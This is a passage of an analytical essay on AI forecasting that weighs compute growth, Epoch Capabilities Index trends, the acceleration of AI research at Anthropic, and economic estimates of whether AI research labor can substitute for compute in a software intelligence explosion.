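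If compute growth slows, the price of renting AI chips would help to explain why. Rental prices rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, though SpaceX cut its prices in November. If chip sales slow while rental prices stay high, chip factories are the limit, and growth could recover once new ones open. A factory planned in 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032. If rental prices fall and hyperscalers cut their orders, the limit is demand or funding. Interest rates on debt without a supplier's guarantee would help to tell which, because they would rise if lenders lost confidence in AI companies while customers still wanted more compute.

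## How much capability does each tenfold increase buy?

Forecasters also need to know how much more capable each increase in compute makes AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that exponential growth in compute has brought only modest gains. He is responding to the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

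### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance improved only linearly as compute grew exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence instead grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

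Research also gets harder as it advances. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold decline in the productivity of chip research, as do Genewein and colleagues. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in who works on them.

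Thorstad concludes that the claim of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. Linear progress is enough for AI to do so. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, and compute grows tenfold a year, AI will reach any fixed level on a predictable date. His argument is therefore more about what happens after general AI than about when it arrives.

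It also depends on how he measures performance. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. The odds are not obviously the better measure, though. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that chess engines now never lose to people, but few would call them infinitely better at chess.

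Thorstad asked his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon and the revenue of AI companies have both grown exponentially since, but neither is clearly a measure of intelligence.

### One trend on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

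score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Kwa's model. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 88% when its capability is two units above. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but these overlap enough to estimate C for every model. Epoch AI then rescales C so that it is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

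The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the ECI. In August 2026, it estimated that the leading score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. It also found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase comes with 15 more points and about ten times the revenue. The table projects these rates forward from mid-2026, using Anthropic's annualized revenue in May as the starting revenue.

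| Years | Effective compute | ECI | Leading company's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 161 | $47 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 176 | $470 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 191 | $4.7 trillion |
| 3 | 1,000 | 206 | $47 trillion |

The ECI column shows steady progress and the revenue column shows explosive growth, but both describe the same AI systems. The last revenue figure is almost as much as the world pays for labor, so revenue can grow this fast for three years only if AI takes over most paid work. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold, revenue would reach about $10 trillion after three years.

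Percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. For example, a model that scores 176 is not 9% more capable than one that scores 161. The size of a point also depends on σ, the curve fitted to the benchmark data. The researchers used an S-shaped curve, but a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fit the data equally well.

### A check within model families

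Epoch AI's published ECI scores allow a rough test of the 15-point figure. Models in the same family share most of their training methods and text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in compute | ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 10 times | 98 to 114 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 405 billion | 51 times | 115 to 129 | 8 |
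| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 32 billion | 64 times | 87 to 119 | 18 |

The AI Futures Project's figure falls within this range, but the range is wide and the scores of small models are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the smallest Llama 2 model spans 16 points. The gains also shrink as models grow. Llama 3.1 gained 11 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 5 between 70 and 405 billion. Whitfill and colleagues found a similar flattening in time horizons. None of these models had the reasoning training that the best models now receive, so the test may not apply to today's best models.

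### From scores to work

The measure that matters for forecasting automation is the share of work that AI can do well and cheaply enough to replace people. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures this. The two scales can also make the same improvement look very different. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 ECI points higher than Opus 4.5, which is an ordinary gain, but its time horizon was 719 minutes, up from 293. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined.

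Economic measures are the least bad option, according to the essay on measuring AI, because they track something people care about directly. Revenue is the easiest to find, but it also depends on prices and on how much of a company's compute goes to serving customers. It doesn't distinguish between a tool that helps a worker and one that replaces the worker.

A steady rise in score can produce a sudden rise in how much work AI can take over, because most jobs require many things to go right. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 91% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Both improvements multiply the odds of getting a step right by about ten, so they count as equal gains on a scale built like the ECI. In practice, AI systems can often notice and correct their mistakes,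 which makes the jump less abrupt.

Something like this happened with the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that, in six months, the best models had gone from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

The same effect appears when AI takes over part of a job. Suppose the share of coding tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

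f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here x rises in proportion to the ECI, and the speed-up from automation, 1 ÷ (1 − f), equals 1 + e^x. The speed-up minus 1 therefore grows exponentially while the score rises linearly, as the AI Futures Project assumes for coding uplift. The table uses Kokotajlo's August inputs: a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, or about 6 ECI points at 15 points a year.

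| ECI | Speed-up in coding | Share of coding tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | 2 times | 50% |
| 173.5 | 5 times | 80% |
| 186 | 17 times | 94% |
| 198.5 | 65 times | 98% |

Each row is ten months after the last. The last row adds only about 4 percentage points to the share of tasks, but it nearly quadruples the speed-up because so little is left for people to do. By this calculation, a score of about 188 gives the 20-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo associates with the Automated Coder. A few tasks that AI cannot learn would cap the speed-up. As Thorstad points out, if a tenth of a process cannot go faster, the whole can go at most ten times as fast.

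So far, models with high benchmark scores have not been able to replace whole jobs. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded in October that AI could not yet automate its jobs. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models with the highest ECI scores did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These results are consistent both with a sudden rise that has not happened yet and with a permanent gap between performance on benchmarks and at work.

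### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI found that the leading ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. A later analysis put the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year.

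Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well, so the data could not show whether the acceleration was over.

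The fourth measure, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. Programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, dominate the other three measures, so progress in other fields may have sped up less.

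The acceleration could also come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and many of them tested the reasoning that new models were good at. According to the essay on measuring AI, benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's measure also combines two sets of tests, one of very short software tasks and one of longer ones, and its trend steepens roughly where the longer tasks take over. The three measures might therefore share one distortion instead of confirming one another. According to the essay, this evidence is far from conclusive, and it would also fit a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

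Progress sped up again in November 2026. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174. The first reasoning models scored 137 in September 2024. Growth of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 167, so the record was about six months ahead of the trend. The leading score had risen by about 28 points a year since June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

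Some of that rise may come from revisions, since new benchmark results can change old scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter. Subtracting two points leaves a pace of about 23 points a year, which is still well above the trend. The switch to reasoning models cannot explain this acceleration, because the earlier record holders were reasoning models too.

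Five months of data are too few to project far ahead. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. However, METR separately estimates that progress inside Anthropic has doubled, which makes it less likely that the November scores are a fluke.

### What this means for compute-based forecasts

As far as outsiders can tell, training compute did not start growing faster when the ECI did. The extra progress must have come from better algorithms, from new ways of using compute, or from changes in the tests. Forecasters who use effective compute usually count all of it as algorithmic progress. The size of their estimate depends on how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds.

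The table uses the range from the model families. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and the ECI rises 15 points a year. The last column shows what would happen if compute growth fell to 2.5-fold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

| Points per tenfold increase | Yearly points from compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year after the slowdown |
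|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 | 15 times | 12.6 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 2 times | 10.5 |
| 18 | 12.6 | 1.4 times | 9.6 |

If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 points, algorithms have driven most of the progress, and a chip shortage would barely slow it. If it adds 18, compute has driven most of the progress, and the same shortage would cut the pace by more than a third. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, which suggests a figure of about 13 points, in the middle of the range. At 15 points, the pace since June would require algorithms to improve about 7- to 15-fold a year, near or above the highest published estimates.

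Before reasoning models, progress was slower than the 15-point figure implies. Training compute grew fivefold a year, which should by itself have added more than 10 points annually, but the best models gained only 6. Either compute added less capability than the AI Futures Project assumes, or the leading models of those years used less compute than the largest training runs.

Reasoning models may have increased the capability gained from additional compute, since they can use it for long practice during training and for longer thinking afterward. If so, a slowdown in chip production would slow progress more than it would have in 2023. Alternatively, developers may have gained a one-time boost by moving compute into a neglected stage of training. That boost would fade once the stage used a large share of total compute, because it could then grow only as fast as the total. Better algorithms,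 a higher return on compute and a temporary boost would all look the same on a chart of ECI scores until the growth of compute changed.

Faster algorithmic progress brings forecast dates closer but makes compute less useful for setting them. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from past capability, so effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for that efficiency, will always match past capability. It helps forecasters only if they can predict algorithmic progress, and Cotra's forecast failed mainly because it mispredicted that progress.

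### A measurement that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of compute directly by training several models with the same methods, including reasoning training, but very different amounts of compute, and then testing them on real work instead of benchmarks. If each tenfold increase in compute let AI do the same additional share of the work, Thorstad's linear pattern would hold for automation too. If the share stayed low and then rose steeply, a small further increase in compute could have a very large effect.

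The test would have to use a fixed list of tasks, chosen before the models exist and graded by people who normally pay for such work. Otherwise, test designers would keep adjusting the tasks to what the newest models can almost do. The test should also record what each model costs to run, since a model that costs more than an employee would not replace one. An AI developer would probably have to train the models, because few others can afford to train models near the frontier.

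Outsiders could still track the share of work that each new model can do. Epoch AI's 11 tasks are a small start, and repeating them with every major release would show whether the share rises steadily or all at once. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an overview of its forecasting work, lists a broader proposal from June 2026 for a version of O*NET (the US government's database of occupations and their tasks) that covers AI research. The share of AI research tasks that AI does would be more useful to forecasters than another benchmark, because the speed of takeoff depends directly on that share.

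## Can AI research advance without more compute?

A software intelligence explosion can happen only if extra research labor makes up for a shortage of chips to run experiments. It is hard to tell from past progress whether extra labor can do this, because the number of researchers, the compute used for experiments and algorithmic efficiency all grew together.

### One record, two readings

Rough numbers show the difficulty. Suppose AI companies triple their research staff each year, but the new hires are less skilled, so effective labor only doubles. Researchers also duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the labor makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Hardware grows fourfold a year, and algorithms become 3 to 4 times as efficient.

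If additional labor caused all the progress, a 1.6-fold increase in labor made algorithms about 3.5 times as efficient. That is 2.7 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of labor, and an explosion requires more than one. If additional hardware caused all of it, adding researchers has no effect. The table shows the cases in between.

| Weight of labor in research | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of labor, with chips fixed |
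|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.9 |
| 33% | 0.4 |
| 0% | 0 |

An explosion is possible only if labor's weight is above about 64%. One way to guess the weight is to ask how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of their compute. If they would work 2.5 times slower, labor's weight is 60%, just below the threshold. If they would work only two times slower, the weight is 70% and an explosion is possible.

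In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) instead infer the weights of compute and labor from spending. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of the budget, and they estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending. With their growth rates for OpenAI, a doubling of labor yields only about 0.3 doublings of efficiency. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reversed these weights in their time-horizon forecast, which would raise the result to about 0.7.

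When Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of the returns to research were above 1, before any correction for scarce compute. They distrust both this measure and data from AI companies, because paper counts in one field leave out ideas borrowed from another, and company data exclude academic work. Academic research probably grew more slowly than company research, so leaving it out makes the returns look too low.

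A doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but it can also make each of them more capable, so its total effect is also uncertain. If that effect equals two doublings of labor, the value in the table's 60% row rises from 0.9 to 1.8.

### Elasticity of substitution

All these calculations assume that labor keeps the same weight no matter how abundant it becomes. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input replaces another. Here, it is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

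If wages double relative to the price of compute and the elasticity of substitution is 0, the company keeps the same mix of researchers and compute, because each researcher needs a fixed number of chips. With an elasticity of 1, it uses twice as much compute per researcher, and with an elasticity of 2, four times as much. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

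The next table shows how much faster research would go if a company added labor without adding chips. It assumes that labor and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The last three rows are fairly close together with ten times the labor, but differ by a factor of 32 with 1,000 times. Observing a modest increase in labor is therefore of little help in predicting the effect of a huge one.

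### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably substitutes.

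The elasticity is 2.58 on this basic approach, which makes an explosion plausible. But the approach treats an operation in 2024 as equal to one in 2014, although models grew enormously in between. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, progress depends on how many such tests they can run. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version that counts near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

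The two versions differ because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a single operation, which fell sharply over the decade. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. Either way, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were substituting it for researchers, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that their research depended on compute.

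Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet doing so changed it completely.

The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute that year, which suggests that research used more compute than training. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias the estimated elasticity if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

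The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second version most, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the analysis holds training compute fixed, only the number of employees can vary, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects how hiring moved with prices, not any change in experiments.

Taken literally, the second version also implies that new ideas have not been getting harder to find, which few people in this debate believe. If only near-frontier experiments mattered and their number stayed constant, algorithms could not have kept improving exponentially while ideas got harder to find.

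### Why the bottleneck may be weaker than it looks

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, examines the economists' argument that limited compute would hold back AI research. One version of the argument uses a formula in which labor and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A company that reached this limit would still make a year of progress at today's pace in about 12 days.

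The limit also depends on the starting point. For a company with today's chips and a single, slow researcher, the same formula would imply that no amount of extra talent could speed up progress more than 30 times, which is hard to believe. The true limit is higher than 30 if labor is the scarcer input today, and lower if compute is. Chips have grown faster than staff for years, which suggests that labor is scarcer, though nobody has measured this.

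Better algorithms can also let a company do more with the chips it already has. Forethought notes that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles on a fixed stock of chips, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Because research labor and experiments would grow together, an intelligence explosion could continue even if neither can easily substitute for the other.

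This argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm raises the effective compute of the largest training run and of the experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The disagreement then depends on how small an experiment can be and still give reliable results. If researchers can trust tests at a thousandth of frontier scale, they can run 1,000 times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that the reliability of small experiments is constant, but AI systems that do research might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

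### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some past discoveries would have been hard to make with small experiments, because their benefits grew with the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers at the frontier gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands. For developers of small models, algorithms improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware.

On a fixed stock of chips, existing algorithms would stop gaining from larger training runs, and new algorithms that benefit from scale would be harder to discover. In roughly the worst case, all the gains that depend on scale, 88% by the study's reconstruction, would disappear, and algorithms that now improve threefold a year would improve only about 1.14-fold. The real loss would be smaller. The transformer was already far more efficient than the older design in the study's small-scale tests, so part of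 its benefit did not require a large run. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing today could also still run experiments far larger than any in the study.

The pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to prefer methods that would do well on larger machines. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that do well at the present scale. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist, because nobody at the frontier has had to search for them.

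### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The best evidence from 2026 concerns Anthropic, where labor seems to have grown suddenly. METR spent eleven weeks there, from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

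*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate also relies on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. According to Mowshowitz, the released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

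METR credits AI with most of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping. Doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast if training compute kept growing at its old pace, because capability depends on both. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, which raises her estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

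She assumes equal weights, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. The table below applies the same formula to other elasticities to show what each would require, without yet allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Elasticity | Labor needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 7.7 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times |
| 2.58 | 4.5 times |

If METR's central estimate is right, labor and compute are probably not strong complements. But choosing among the other rows would require knowing the productivity of Anthropic's researchers to within a factor of two, and the available estimates range from 1.3 to 12. Even the first row remains possible at the low end of METR's range. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve about 1.6 times as fast, and a fourfold increase in labor would be enough to achieve that.

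In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that the company also gave its researchers more chips. If it did, he calculates, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. He illustrates this with a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew fivefold, progress would be five times as fast, but if only labor did, it would be 2.4 times as fast.

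Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives because the data are not public. METR saw evidence that it had to redact, and some of it might address his claim. Either way, Anthropic's total compute grew throughout the period. The assessment therefore shows that AI can speed up research on tasks with clear criteria for success at a company with a growing supply of chips. No frontier company has yet tried to make progress without adding chips.

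### Getting more from each experiment

AI could also relieve a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding ability. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments on a single H100 chip. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

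A model's compute multiplier is the chip time an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human attempt. The leading multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

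Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, and no company's supply of chips grows nearly that fast. If the trend held in frontier research, better judgment could replace growth in experiment compute for some time. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August inputs. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

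Another of their measurements, the ratio of the models' final scores to the experts' regardless of how much compute each used, supports a more cautious view. This ratio has doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth shows no acceleration. The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model beats the expert's best score, but not by how much. Models have become much faster at matching human results, but their lead in final scores is growing far more slowly. An explosion on fixed chips would depend on results beyond the human level.

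Each task also comes with a fast, reliable score, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to devise their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Results from a single chip are also weak evidence about experiments that need thousands.

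None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human submissions, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The best human experts were better at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

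*TasteVal* gives everyone the same problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A good idea may be one that nobody else had, so resemblance to published work is an imperfect standard. Experts also disagree about which proposals are better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice only 77% of the time in TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals.

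Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking can replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute and cost 53% more to run, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain in efficiency. A model that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. When predicting the results of 1,173 past experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030.

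### Experiments that would narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. In one such experiment, they could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, then compare the four combinations to measure how much of past software progress came from better training data. If most of it did, an intelligence explosion would be less likely, since AI systems doing research can't produce good data by reasoning alone.

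Another experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and compare the algorithms they find. With the growth rates used at the start of this section, the results would favor an explosion if having a tenth of the compute slowed a team by a factor of less than about 2.3, and would count against one if the slowdown were larger.

Varying the amount of AI labor as well would help measure the elasticity. If ten times as much labor raised output by the same percentage for teams with few chips as for teams with many, the elasticity would be close to 1. If it raised output less for teams with few chips, labor and compute would be complements. Each run in *TasteVal* cost little, so researchers could probably afford hundreds of such trials with AI teams on small tasks.

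A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubts that this is the right approach and would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as difficulty learning on the job. That would help show when AI can supply the labor, but not how much the labor would achieve without more chips.

Small experiments would be informative only if their results carry over to large models, and Ho and Whitfill propose a separate test of whether they do. Researchers would take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in progressively larger ones. If the ranking of algorithms stayed the same, a company with a fixed stock of chips could do most of its research in small experiments. If the ranking often changed, the company would need near-frontier experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Only a few companies could carry out the test's final step, because it would require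 enough compute for a frontier training run.
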